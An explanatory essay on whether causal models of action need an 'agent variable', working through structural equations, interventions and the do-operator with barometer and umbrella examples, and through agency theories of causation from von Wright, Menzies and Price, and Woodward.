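# Does AI agency require an agent variable in causal models of actions?

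## What could "the agent" be in a causal model?

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what in a system, such as how a harvest depends on rain and fertiliser, or a person's income on schooling. People build these models to work out what would happen if somebody changed something, a question that records of the past leave open. The method goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists have added to it. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use causal models to describe systems that act.

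A causal model can show what follows from opening a window without mentioning who opens it. One might suspect that such a model is missing something, since an action needs an actor. Another possibility is that an "agent variable" would add nothing to a model that already contains the action, the rule that produces it, and the states of mind or machine behind that rule. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the agent would be if it were a variable.

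### Variables, equations and interventions

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether it rains, how high a flame burns or what someone does. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill, and three equations describe it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

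The knob, the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat all range from 0 to 3. For the knob, 0 is off and 3 is high; for the meat, 0 is raw and 3 is well done. The other variables are 0 or 1. These are structural equations, each with an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The order matters because turning up the gas raises the flame, but a higher flame does not turn the knob. To mark the direction, many authors write ":=" instead of "=", as in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026).

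The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right side of its equation. The graph contains less information than the equations, because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter but not that their values are multiplied.

Most systems are less predictable than the grill, so an equation usually includes a noise term for anything else that affects the variable. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The equations and this distribution determine every other probability in the model.

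An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others alone. Suppose the gas is on, the knob is at 3 and the meat is heading for well done. Someone overrides the burner, perhaps with kerosene and a match, so that the flame is low whatever the knob and igniter do. Flame = 1 replaces the equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes affect only what lies downstream along the arrows. This intervention is usually written do(Flame = 1), where "do" is the do-operator.

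### Seeing a low barometer and making one

The textbook example of the difference between seeing and doing is a barometer and a storm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Richard Jeffrey (1969). In Jeffrey's example, falling air pressure causes both, but two variables are enough here, the weather and the barometer reading. Suppose that rain has probability 1/2, and that the barometer reads low with probability 3/4 if it rains and 1/4 if it is dry. In equations, a fair coin decides the weather, and the barometer reads low for rain and high for dry unless its noise term flips the reading, which happens with probability 1/4.

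Someone sees that the barometer is low. The probability of rain and a low reading is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the probability of dry weather and a low reading is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The total probability of a low reading is therefore 1/2, so P(rain | low) = (3/8) ÷ (1/2) = 3/4.

Now suppose someone pushes the needle down and holds it there. The equation for the reading becomes Reading := low, but the equation for the weather doesn't change, so P(rain | do(low)) = 1/2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a general method for calculating such probabilities in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), a conference paper from 1994. He divides the ordinary joint probability by the probability of the forced value given its usual causes, because that factor no longer applies after the intervention. This gives 3/8 ÷ 3/4 = 1/2 for rain and 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 1/2 for dry weather.

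The joint probabilities alone would not have determined the causal direction. Adaptive Agents' *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, an online tutorial on work by the AI researcher Pedro Ortega, describes a robot with these same numbers that considers two possible worlds. In the ordinary world the weather moves the barometer, and in the reversed world the barometer moves the weather. Both give 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8 for the four combinations, so the robot could never distinguish them by observation alone. It can distinguish them by forcing one variable and observing the other. In the reversed world, P(rain | do(low)) is 3/4.

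Nobody appears in any of this arithmetic. A child could have pushed the needle, or a faulty spring, and the answer would still be 1/2, provided that the push had no link of its own with the weather. (A draught would be a poor choice.)

### Five things that might be the agent

Pearl considered an "engineering solution" that includes the acting agents as variables in the model. A person who tampers with the barometer would enter the model as "Squeezing the barometer", and ordinary conditioning on that variable would replace the do-operator. Pearl avoids this partly because the modeller would have to foresee every relevant act. For a faulty circuit, that means adding a node for each component someone might replace and each voltage source someone might connect. But his "agent variable" represents an act rather than an agent. Its values are degrees of squeezing, and the model still leaves out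 the person who squeezes.

That slippage is easy because at least five different things can be taken for "the agent" in a model. One way to distinguish them is to ask what values each can take and how it would be set. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) notes that a causal model has to assume a definite procedure for measuring and setting each of its variables, and there seems to be no reason to exempt an agent variable.

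Suppose Ada looks at the barometer every morning and then takes her umbrella or leaves it. If she leaves it and it rains, she gets wet.

| Candidate | What its values would be | How one would intervene on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action variable | Ada takes the umbrella, or she leaves it. | Put the umbrella in her bag, whatever the barometer reads. |
| Regime indicator | Idle (Ada does what she usually would), do(take) or do(leave). | Switch from idle to do(take), so that something outside the model sets the action. |
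| Decision rule | Always take it, never take it, take it when the reading is low, or take it when the reading is high. | Talk her into another rule, then let her follow it. |
| Self variable | Ways in which Ada may represent herself, such as "I am doing this" and "this is happening to me". | Alter that state and hold everything else in her fixed. |
| The whole actor | Unclear: perhaps Ada or someone else, perhaps Ada present or absent. | Exchange Ada for another person with the same rule, beliefs and desires. |

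The action variable and the decision rule are the easiest to confuse, but intervening on them has different effects. If the decision rule is set to "take the umbrella when the reading is low", Ada gets wet only when it rains and the reading is high, which has probability 1/8. If it is set to "take the umbrella when the reading is high", she gets wet with probability 3/8. The intervention do(leave) sets the action itself, and she then gets wet with probability 1/2 under either rule, because the rule no longer affects whether she carries the umbrella.

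The decision rule is one kind of mechanism variable, which fixes how another variable depends on its direct causes. Hammond and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), give every decision in a model an extra parent for its rule and every other variable an extra parent for its parameters. They also allow arrows from the other mechanisms into the rule, since agents typically choose a rule based on how the rest of the game works. If Ada's umbrella began to leak, she would presumably stop carrying it. The adaptation test relies on this dependence, since it counts a system as an agent if its decision rule would change when the effects of its actions changed.

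A regime indicator shows whether an action's value comes from its usual causes or is set from outside. It comes closest to representing an outside intervener, but it doesn't identify who intervened. Its value is do(take) whether Ada's mother or a burglar packed the umbrella.

"The agent" could be a self variable, a state inside the system that represents the system as the one taking the action. This state would have to be able to differ while the decision rule and the reading stay the same. Ada's decision rule links readings to umbrellas and need not contain any representation of Ada. A thermostat has a rule too, but few people would say it represents itself as the one that turns on the heating.

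The whole actor is the strangest of the five candidates and the only agent variable in the strict sense, meaning a variable for the actor in addition to the actions, rules and states already in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats the event-causal theory as the standard view. On this theory, an action is a movement that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Defenders of agent causation deny that this is enough. They hold that the agent, a persisting thing rather than an event, is itself a cause of the action, and that no set of events inside the agent can replace it. This view is hard to express in a causal model, where a variable's value normally stands for an event, a property or a quantity. "Ada believes it will rain" can be true or false on a given morning, but it is much less clear what it would mean for *Ada* to take one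 value on Monday and another on Tuesday.

### The modeller, the system and the world

"Does the model need an agent?" can be a question about what a modeller must write down to get the right answers, what the acting system must represent to act, or what exists. People switch between these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose nearly optimally under each of a large family of changes to their environment. For nearly all decision problems of a certain type, an observer who knows the agent's goal can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Levine points out that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents this model internally, or whether it does so at all. Similarly, if an observer finds a self variable useful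 in describing a machine, that does not show that the machine represents such a variable internally.

Ortega (2014) argues that Bayesian probability theory, a theory of how a subject should revise beliefs, must include causal interventions before it can model agency. If a robot pushes a barometer's needle down and then treats the low reading as evidence about the weather, it will wrongly expect rain, so it has to treat its own acts as interventions. According to the Adaptive Agents tutorial, such a robot "will always perceive itself as the originator of its actions", even where its internal state fully determines them. "Perceive" is a strong word for following this rule. But even if the word is right, the robot would only represent itself as an originator, and the world would contain no originator beyond the robot's ordinary states.

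Philosophers disagree about how much a successful description can establish about what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency contrasts Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism with a form of realism. Instrumentalism holds that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing whenever doing so yields good predictions, while realism also requires the thing to have the right internal states. Causal models in general raise the same issue. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* begins from Blanchard and Schaffer's remark that one may ask of any representation whether it is faithful to reality.

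Leaving something out of a model does not amount to denying it, either. The equations for the grill don't include oxygen, but they presuppose enough of it for a flame. Ada may be absent from the umbrella model in the same way, since every line of it presupposes that she is alive and at home.

### When a model needs a variable

Whether a causal model needs a variable always depends on what someone wants to find out. The model needs the variable if, without it, they can't get a prediction under intervention, an attribution or an explanation that they want. For example, a model of a barbecue in the garden doesn't need a variable for oxygen, but a model of a grill in a sealed room does, because its predictions about the flame would be wrong without one.

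Prediction under intervention, such as P(rain | do(low)), is the clearest ground. Attribution concerns particular cases after the fact. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes it as asking whether one event can be deemed "responsible" for another. His examples of causal questions include what caused a given person's death and whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination. Explanation is the loosest ground because people differ over what they accept as an explanation. The case for including a variable is weak if it only seems to explain something and no prediction or attribution depends on it.

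Under this test, whether Ada's decision rule needs its own node depends on the question. Replacing the equation for her action is enough to work out how often she would get wet under another rule. But a model of how a leaking umbrella would change her habits needs a node for the rule, because the leak affects the rule and a causal arrow must end at a node.

The whole actor is harder to justify as a variable. If a stranger with the same rule, beliefs and desires replaced Ada, the probability of getting wet would still be 1/8, and no prediction about umbrellas or rain would change. A defender of agent causation can answer that the act would now be the stranger's rather than Ada's, which is a difference in attribution even if no probability changes. But a label for the person whose rule and states the model describes would also record that difference, so the defender has to show that the difference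 requires a further cause.

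## Can a causal model contain an action that nobody performs?

In the umbrella model, no equation determines do(leave), and no variable stands for the person who leaves the umbrella at home. Causal models usually contain actions in this form. The modeller takes "set X to the value x" as a basic operation and works out what follows. Pearl (2013) calls operations of the form do(x) "primitive interventions" in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*.

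### Deleting a factor

The calculation needs only three variables: the weather, Ada's umbrella and whether she gets wet. The barometer is not in the graph. Its errors count as noise in what Ada does, so she takes the umbrella with probability 3/4 on a rainy morning and 1/4 on a dry one. Her street is windier than before, and on one rainy day in three, a gust turns the umbrella inside out and she gets wet anyway. Without the umbrella, she always gets wet in the rain. She never gets wet on a dry day.

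The weather has arrows to the umbrella and to Ada's getting wet, and the umbrella has an arrow to her getting wet. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(weather, umbrella, wet) = P(weather) × P(umbrella | weather) × P(wet | weather, umbrella)

For a rainy day on which Ada takes the umbrella and gets wet, this is 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/8.

To calculate the effect of do(take), delete the umbrella's factor and keep the other two:

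P(weather, wet | do(take)) = P(weather) × P(wet | weather, take)

The probability that it rains and Ada gets wet is now 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and every combination in which she leaves the umbrella has probability 0. This calculation uses the truncated factorisation, which works for any number of variables. The probability of a combination after do(Xᵢ = x) is the product of P(xⱼ | paⱼ) over every variable except Xᵢ, where paⱼ are the values of Xⱼ's direct causes. Combinations in which Xᵢ has some other value get 0. Deleting the factor for Xᵢ gives the same result as dividing by it, as Pearl did for the barometer.

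| Weather | Umbrella | Ada | Ordinary probability | After do(take) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Taken | Wet | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Rain | Taken | Not wet | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rain | Left | Wet | 1/8 | 0 |
| Dry | Taken | Not wet | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Dry | Left | Not wet | 3/8 | 0 |

Suppose a neighbour keeps a diary of Ada's mornings. Ada takes her umbrella on half the days and leaves it on the other half, and she gets wet on 1/4 of the days in each group. The umbrella cuts her chance of getting wet from 1/2 under do(leave) to 1/6 under do(take). But because she mostly carries it when it rains, the neighbour might well conclude from the diary that it is useless.

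If the diary also records the weather, the neighbour can get the right answer without touching the umbrella. With the umbrella, Ada gets wet on 1/3 of rainy days and on no dry days. Rainy and dry days are equally common, so the weighted average is 1/3 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/6. Huber derives the general formula in *Intervening is Conditioning*, using the variable's direct causes in place of the weather. So a model can predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out.

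### A variable for the regime

Pearl's 1994 calculus treats do(X = x) as a second kind of conditioning, in which X is held at x "by deliberate action". Ordinary conditioning can replace it if the modeller adds a regime indicator to the graph.

The indicator, F, has an arrow to the umbrella and can be idle, do(take) or do(leave). Heckerman and Shachter report in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) that Pearl gives every variable in a model an indicator of this sort. Each variable is then a function of its direct causes, its indicator and its noise term. If the indicator is set to do(x), the variable takes the value x whatever the other inputs are.

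Costa and Shrapnel (2016), in *Quantum causal modelling*, write the same idea in probabilities as part of a review of classical causal models. For Ada, the joint probability given the regime is

P(weather, umbrella, wet | F) = P(weather) × P(umbrella | weather, F) × P(wet | weather, umbrella)

When F is idle, the middle factor has its usual values, 3/4 and 1/4, and the product gives the ordinary probabilities in the table. When F is do(take), the middle factor is 1 if Ada takes the umbrella and 0 if she leaves it. The product then reduces to the truncated factorisation, so P(wet | F = do(take)) = P(wet | do(take)) = 1/6. The calculation doesn't need a probability for F, so the modeller doesn't have to estimate how often anyone intervenes on whether Ada takes the umbrella.

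The equality depends on two arrows being absent from the graph. The first would run from the weather to F. If Ada's mother packs the umbrella only when it is already raining, learning that she packed it raises the probability of rain to 1, and Ada gets wet with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6. The second would run directly from F to Ada's getting wet. If her mother packs the umbrella and always packs a raincoat with it, the factor for getting wet is wrong as well.

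Within those limits, anything can set F, which marks a source of change and not an actor. Costa and Shrapnel say it is "of no particular significance" whether a human agent, a pre-programmed device or nature intervenes. An intervention variable, in their account, is only a parameter that has to be fixed independently of the variables in the model. A coin toss meets that condition. So does a storm that blew Ada's umbrella into the river last month, if last month's storms have nothing to do with today's weather. (A storm this morning would not do, since it brings rain.)

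Costa and Shrapnel also use the indicator to define causation, counting X as a cause of Y if the indicator for X correlates with Y. Ada's umbrella meets this definition because switching F from do(leave) to do(take) changes her chance of getting wet, even though the umbrella and getting wet are statistically independent in the neighbour's diary.

In Costa and Shrapnel's general definition, an intervention is any change to the mechanism that produces a variable. It need not fix the variable's value, and the existing causes may keep some of their influence. Suppose a note on the door halves how often Ada leaves the umbrella at home, both when it rains and when it is dry. She then takes it with probability 7/8 when it rains and 5/8 when it is dry. The modeller can give F a further value, "note on the door", and replace the umbrella's factor instead of deleting it. Ada's chance of getting wet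 falls from 6/24 to 5/24, and the weather still affects whether she takes the umbrella.

Huber also reaches post-intervention probabilities by conditioning, but without a regime indicator. When we learn of an intervention, we learn that something has *made* the statement "Ada takes the umbrella" true, which is more information than learning that it is true. Huber represents the extra information by holding fixed the context, which is a complete list of the noise values. He conditions on the umbrella being taken within each context, then averages over the contexts. But a context already determines whether Ada takes the umbrella. In a context where she would leave it, taking it has probability 0, so the ordinary conditional probability is undefined. Huber notes the general problem of undefined conditional probabilities and replies that one can always consult the causal model. That works, but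 the missing numbers then come from the model's equations. The regime indicator avoids the difficulty because do(take) changes the mechanism, so taking the umbrella has probability 1 in every context.

### Acts and options

"Action" can also mean either something a person does or something a person could do. Pearl calls the first an act and keeps "action" for the second. An act is behaviour seen from outside, and it has causes, while an action is an option someone considers while deliberating, before anyone has done it.

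When the neighbour sees Ada go out with her umbrella, he sees an act, which is evidence about its causes, and he can infer that P(rain | take) = 3/4. While Ada is still deciding, "take the umbrella" is an action in Pearl's sense, and considering it gives her no evidence about rain, so P(rain | do(take)) = 1/2. Once she has gone out with the umbrella, the same event is an act, and she can treat it as evidence as the neighbour does. In the graph, the umbrella variable under the idle regime represents the act, while do(take) and do(leave) represent the options.

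Ada can't both take the umbrella and leave it, so she won't do at least one of them. Anyone who compares options needs a model that includes actions nobody will perform.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, explains what goes wrong if a person uses the probabilities of acts to choose between actions. His rule for choosing is to maximise expected utility:

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(X = x)) × U(y)

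The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and U(y) is how good y is. If P(y | X = x) replaced the interventional probability, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

Ada would make a similar mistake if her barometer were away for repair and she relied on the neighbour's diary. Suppose carrying the umbrella is 1 unit of trouble and getting wet is 12. From the diary, she would calculate an expected trouble of 1 + 12 × 1/4 = 4 for taking the umbrella and 12 × 1/4 = 3 for leaving it, so she would leave it. The interventional probabilities give 1 + 12 × 1/6 = 3 for taking it and 12 × 1/2 = 6 for leaving it, so taking it is better.

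Ortega formalizes a related division by modeling the inside and outside of the deliberating subject as two players in a game with imperfect information. Pearl's distinction requires only a model in which the option has no incoming arrows, not a second player.

### Causes defined by decisions

Heckerman and Shachter think it is a mistake to treat intervention as basic, because recognising one requires causal knowledge. In their example, someone gives a person a large sum of money and tells him it is stolen. If he doesn't care where the money came from, the gift intervenes only on whether he considers himself wealthy. If he is more typical, the gift also affects his happiness directly, so it isn't a clean intervention on wealth. One has to decide whether the gift directly causes happiness before using it to find out whether wealth does.

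They start instead from choices, following the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision variable has as its values the acts that a person can choose between, and every other variable is a chance variable. A "state of the world" settles what would happen under each act. Ada has two acts and two outcomes, which makes 2² = 4 conceivable states:

- She stays dry whatever she does (probability 1/2, because the weather is dry).
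- She gets wet only if she leaves the umbrella (probability 1/3, for rain without a gust).
- She gets wet either way (probability 1/6, for rain with a gust).
- She gets wet only if she takes the umbrella (probability 0).

A decision is a cause of a chance variable if, in at least one state that the person considers possible, two choices would give the variable different values. Ada's decision is a cause of her getting wet because, in the state with probability 1/3, whether she gets wet depends on her choice.

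This definition can detect a cause even when it doesn't change the probability of its effect. Heckerman and Shachter describe a bet on a fair coin, where the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether the bet is on heads or tails, so the bet and the win are statistically independent. But in each state of the world one bet wins and the other loses, so the bet is a cause of winning. Costa and Shrapnel's test would miss this if it were applied only to the bet and the win, because switching the bet doesn't change the probability of winning. The test would have to include the result of the toss as well.

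A chance variable can be a cause too, but only with respect to some decision. Suppose a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient may or may not follow the advice. If both recommendations would lead the patient to make the same choice about the treatment, they would also lead to the same result, cured or not. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation. In general, a set of variables C causes x with respect to the decisions D if, in every state considered possible, any two acts that give C the same values also give x the same value, and no smaller subset of C meets this condition.

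Causal claims can therefore change with the available decisions. For example, someone might believe that sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing the chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery at birth. A clearer example is a gas in an insulated cylinder with a movable lid. Pressure is a cause of volume if someone puts weights on the lid, but volume is a cause of pressure if someone fixes the lid at a certain height. The two operations can't both be available at once, so the direction of the arrow between pressure and volume depends on which operation is meant.

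Heckerman and Shachter's definition refers to a person's options and beliefs about possible states, but the model has a variable only for the decision, not for the person. In their framework, decision variables "can not be caused" because the decision maker controls them. The decision doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. For example, they say one can imagine a therapy that alters a patient's genes in order to ask whether the genes affect a cure. The philosopher James Woodward goes further and defines an intervention in causal terms, without a decision maker.

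### Actions that transform a state

A modeller can write do(X = x) without knowing how X comes to equal x, but a robot that issues commands to its motors has to know how. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) asks which of a robot's movements should count as interventions, and starts from a broader notion of action. Cohen defines an action as a function that maps each possible state of the world to the state the world will be in afterwards. A process then runs and turns the new state into an outcome.

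His example is a robot arm with a camera and a set of dominoes. The robot can set up a whole row, add or remove a domino, put a barrier between two dominoes, and choose which domino to push and in which direction. The process consists of pushing the chosen domino and waiting until everything has fallen.

The result of such actions may depend on their order. If the robot sets up a full row and then removes the fourth domino, the fall may stop at the gap. If it removes the fourth domino and then sets up a full row, the new row replaces whatever was on the table, so there is no gap. The do-operator cannot represent this difference. In a structural causal model, interventions on two different variables give the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same variable, only the last one takes effect.

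An action also doesn't have to be surgical. Cohen calls an intervention surgical if it disables exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one, while the others continue to hold. A robot arm that carefully lifts out one domino comes close to this, but an arm that knocks over two neighbours on the way does not. Even a careful push from the other end of the row reverses the arrows between the dominoes. The fall of the fourth domino then causes the fall of the third, instead of the other way round, so a single causal graph can't describe all of the robot's options.

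Structural causal models are a special case of this theory. To encode one, Cohen defines the state as the noise values plus an entry for each variable that records the mechanism now in force. The entry is either the variable's usual equation or a fixed value. It works like a regime indicator, with the usual equation in place of idle. The action do(take) overwrites the umbrella's entry.

Cohen also gives a test of whether a simplified model is true to the physical system. The robot can act on the real dominoes and then describe the result in the model's terms, or it can describe the dominoes first and then apply the corresponding action in the model. The model is accurate if both orders give the same description for every action, and the same must hold for the process that follows. When a modeller defines do(X = x) only by its result, there is no physical action to compare it with.

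Cohen begins with an agent, such as a robot, and an environment. He gets each action by letting the agent follow a policy, a rule for choosing movements, until some stopping point. The state includes the agent's memory, but once he has the function from states to states, he drops the details of the agent. The theory can also include actions for which no policy exists. Cohen asks, for example, what would happen to the tides if we removed the moon, which people can think about without knowing how to remove it. He leaves open which of these "virtual actions" a theory should admit, though he suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones are of interest.

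His paper is a theoretical sketch and reports no experiments with real robots. It also assumes, for simplicity, that every action is always available. This assumption is harmless when modeling what would follow from an action, but it matters when explaining a choice.

### Why this action?

Shachter and Heckerman argue in *Why did they do that?* that explaining a decision requires knowing the decision maker's alternatives and preferences, in addition to causal reasoning. A patient with a serious disease would presumably like to choose do(disease = false) with no side effects, but her doctor can offer only treatments. A model that contains do(disease = false) may predict the effects of that intervention perfectly without helping to explain why she chose one drug over another.

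Their example of a driver running a short errand shows how the three parts fit together. The driver can pay for parking or risk a fine, and should pay if the expected fine, which is the probability of getting caught times the fine, is greater than the price of parking. If parking costs 3 and the fine is 60, the driver should pay when the risk is 1 in 10, since the expected fine is 6. If the risk falls to 1 in 30, the expected fine is 2, so not paying is cheaper. A causal model with do(pay) and do(don't pay) can give the risk of a fine under each option, both before and after the town dismisses half its wardens, but it cannot predict that more drivers will then stop paying.

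The umbrella model has the same gap. Suppose strong wind makes the umbrella fail on every rainy day. Once the modeller changes the factor for getting wet, the model correctly gives a 1/2 probability of getting wet under both do(take) and do(leave). But the probability of taking the umbrella remains 3/4 on rainy mornings and 1/4 on dry ones, so the model predicts that Ada will still carry an umbrella that never keeps her dry. She would more likely leave it in the cupboard, as she would a leaking one. To predict that, a model needs a node for her decision rule.

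## Does the idea of an intervention presuppose an agent?

The umbrella model gives the right numbers for do(take) without a variable for whoever packs the umbrella. But an agent might still be part of what people mean when they say that the umbrella keeps Ada dry. According to agency theories of causation, to call A a cause of B is to say that someone could use A to bring about B. If these theories are right, every arrow in a causal graph refers to a possible agent, even in a graph of the moon and the tides.

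### Causes as means to an end

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright set out such a theory in 1971. *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* quotes his definition, in which p is a cause of q if and only if we could bring about q by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p. Under this definition, p can be a cause of q even if nobody actually does p.

"Doing" and "bringing about" already sound like causal words, so the definition looks circular. James Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives von Wright's answer, which is that the connection between an action and its result is logical rather than causal. If the window stays shut, nobody has opened it, so the open window is part of the action of opening it and not one of its effects. Von Wright accepted that, on this answer, human action has to be as basic a concept as causation.

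Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed the idea further in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). For them, A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be "an effective means by which a free agent could bring ..." B. They spell this out with agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability B would have if an agent chose to make A happen, so that A begins with a free act and not with its usual causes. A is a cause of B if this probability is higher than the unconditional probability of B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious.

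In the barometer example, the agent probability of rain given a low reading is 1/2, the same as the unconditional probability, so the barometer does not cause rain. The agent probability that Ada stays dry given that she takes the umbrella is 5/6, compared with 3/4 over all days, so taking the umbrella is a cause of her staying dry. In both cases the do-operator gives the same number as the agent probability.

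Menzies and Price compare causation with colour. On one familiar theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. Red is then a secondary quality, a property we can explain only by referring to a human response. Menzies and Price think causation is similar, except that people have the relevant response as agents rather than as observers.

### Circles, earthquakes and intelligent trees

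Menzies and Price use the comparison with colour to answer the charge of circularity. A child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition that contains other colour words. In the same way, people learn what it is to bring something about by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, which they start doing long before they have any causal concepts. Woodward took this for old-fashioned empiricism, in which concepts come from passive experience. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant experience of doing something rather than watching it, as in an advertisement for an experienced teacher.

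Causes that nobody can manipulate are harder to deal with. Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, but people can't make volcanoes erupt. Von Wright broke the eruption into smaller events, such as a stone hitting a man on the head or a roof collapsing under a load, because people can bring about events of those kinds. In Menzies and Price's example, friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Seismologists can't move the plates, but they can move the parts of a simulation. Menzies and Price say that if the simulation resembles the real plates in its intrinsic, non-causal features, we may infer that the friction caused the earthquake.

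Woodward doubts that anyone can describe the resemblance between a small model and what it simulates in non-causal terms. Small models often fail to "scale up", because processes that make no difference on a laboratory bench matter a great deal over hundreds of kilometres. A good simulation seems to be one that involves the same causal processes, which makes the explanation of "cause" circular. He also doesn't think it helps to ask what *would* happen if agents were there to move things. The very early universe was too hot for atoms, let alone agents, and it is unclear what situation we are supposed to imagine. Price answers that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, so he needs some principle for extending the concept from familiar cases to remote ones, and an agency theorist can use the same principle. This seems a fair defence of applying the theory to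 remote cases, but it doesn't rescue the reduction of causal claims to non-causal ones, since the principle may itself be causal.

A third objection is that an agency theory makes causation depend on human powers, so that there would be no causes if there were no people. Menzies and Price again reply by comparing causation to colour. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our own standard of redness to them, and we can apply our own concept of a cause to a lifeless planet in the same way. They add that stronger or weaker agents would recognise the same causes as we do, since all of them would reason by analogy from what they can manipulate to what they can't. On their view, only creatures with no power to act, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, would have no concept of causation.

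### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward has another objection that applies directly to agent probabilities. Something an agent freely brings about can correlate with an outcome without causing it. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and then freely sets the barometer needle to match. The readings she produces still correlate with storms, although they don't cause them. Or suppose a doctor freely gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because being treated raises their spirits. Swallowing the drug correlates with recovery but doesn't cause it.

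What matters, then, is how the act is connected to everything else. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock define an intervention I on a variable X with respect to a second variable Y, using four conditions:

- **M1:** I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its previous causes.
- **M2:** I does not cause Y directly, by a route that bypasses X.
- **M3:** No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
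- **M4:** I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they have, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be whether Ada takes the umbrella and Y whether she gets wet. The note on the door fails M1 because the weather still influences whether she takes it. Her mother's act fails M2 if she packs a raincoat along with the umbrella, and M3 if she packs the umbrella because it is raining. M4 requires the weather and the wind to be what they would have been anyway. Of the free acts, that of the experimenter with the barometer violates M3 and the doctor's violates M2.

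None of the four conditions refers to an agent, a choice or a purpose. As in Costa and Shrapnel's account, a process that involves no living thing can be an intervention, and scientists call this a natural experiment. A human act can also be an intervention, but only because of its causal features.

However, this definition can't explain causation in non-causal terms, since "cause" appears in every condition. Woodward thinks the circularity is harmless. To check that I is an intervention on X, one needs to know about the causes of I and about its other routes to Y, but not whether X causes Y. One can then learn whether X causes Y by seeing whether they remain correlated. This answers part of Heckerman and Shachter's complaint that recognising an intervention takes causal knowledge, because the knowledge it does take doesn't include what the experiment is meant to find out.

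Price accepts that not all free acts are interventions, and thinks an agency theorist can accept this too. He compares the case to a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop and at first judges colours by how the ties look, then learns to correct for unusual lighting. People similarly start by trusting their own actions to show what causes what, as when someone flips an unfamiliar wall switch and watches which lamp comes on, and later learn when not to. Woodward describes human causal learning in much the same way, but he and Price disagree about which notion, agency or intervention, explains the other. Woodward takes interventions to be an ordinary kind of causal process that happens to include many human actions, while Price thinks we can pick out that kind of process only from an agent's standpoint.

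### The deliberator's point of view

Price calls his project philosophical anthropology, which means explaining why creatures like us talk and think in causal terms. He no longer defends the agency theory as an account of what causation is, so the threat of circularity is less serious. The anthropologist may use causal words to describe how people came to have causal concepts, provided the people didn't already need those concepts to acquire them. They had to be agents to do so, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents.

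*Causal Perspectivalism* (Price 2005) gives an abstract description of a deliberator's situation, and Price's reply to Woodward quotes the details. A deliberator divides matters of fact into those she takes to be up to her and those she holds fixed. Some things are up to her directly, like taking an umbrella, and others indirectly, like staying dry. She holds fixed whatever she knows, or could know before she chooses, because she can't coherently treat a fact both as information for her decision and as something the decision will settle. To act is to move something from the first group to the second.

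Price derives the direction of causation from this. When Ada decides at eight in the morning, she could already have found out whether it rained last night, so last night's rain is fixed. She couldn't yet have found out whether she will be wet at nine, so she could bring that about. Causes therefore come before their effects because of what agents like us can know before we act.

Price imagines agents whose lives run in the opposite direction to ours, in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow, the direction in which heat spreads out and disorder grows, is reversed. They would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and he sees no neutral sense in which we would be right. He compares this to the word "foreigner". People on both sides of a border use it with the same meaning, but each side applies it to the other. Foreigners are real, and one can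 count them and study where they live, but who counts as a foreigner depends on who is speaking.

When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some. Woodward's explanation is that the stranger's visit was not a "serious possibility", and he admits that which possibilities we take seriously depends partly on our interests. In Price's terms, we hold the stranger's behaviour fixed and treat the behaviour of the patient's doctor as open.

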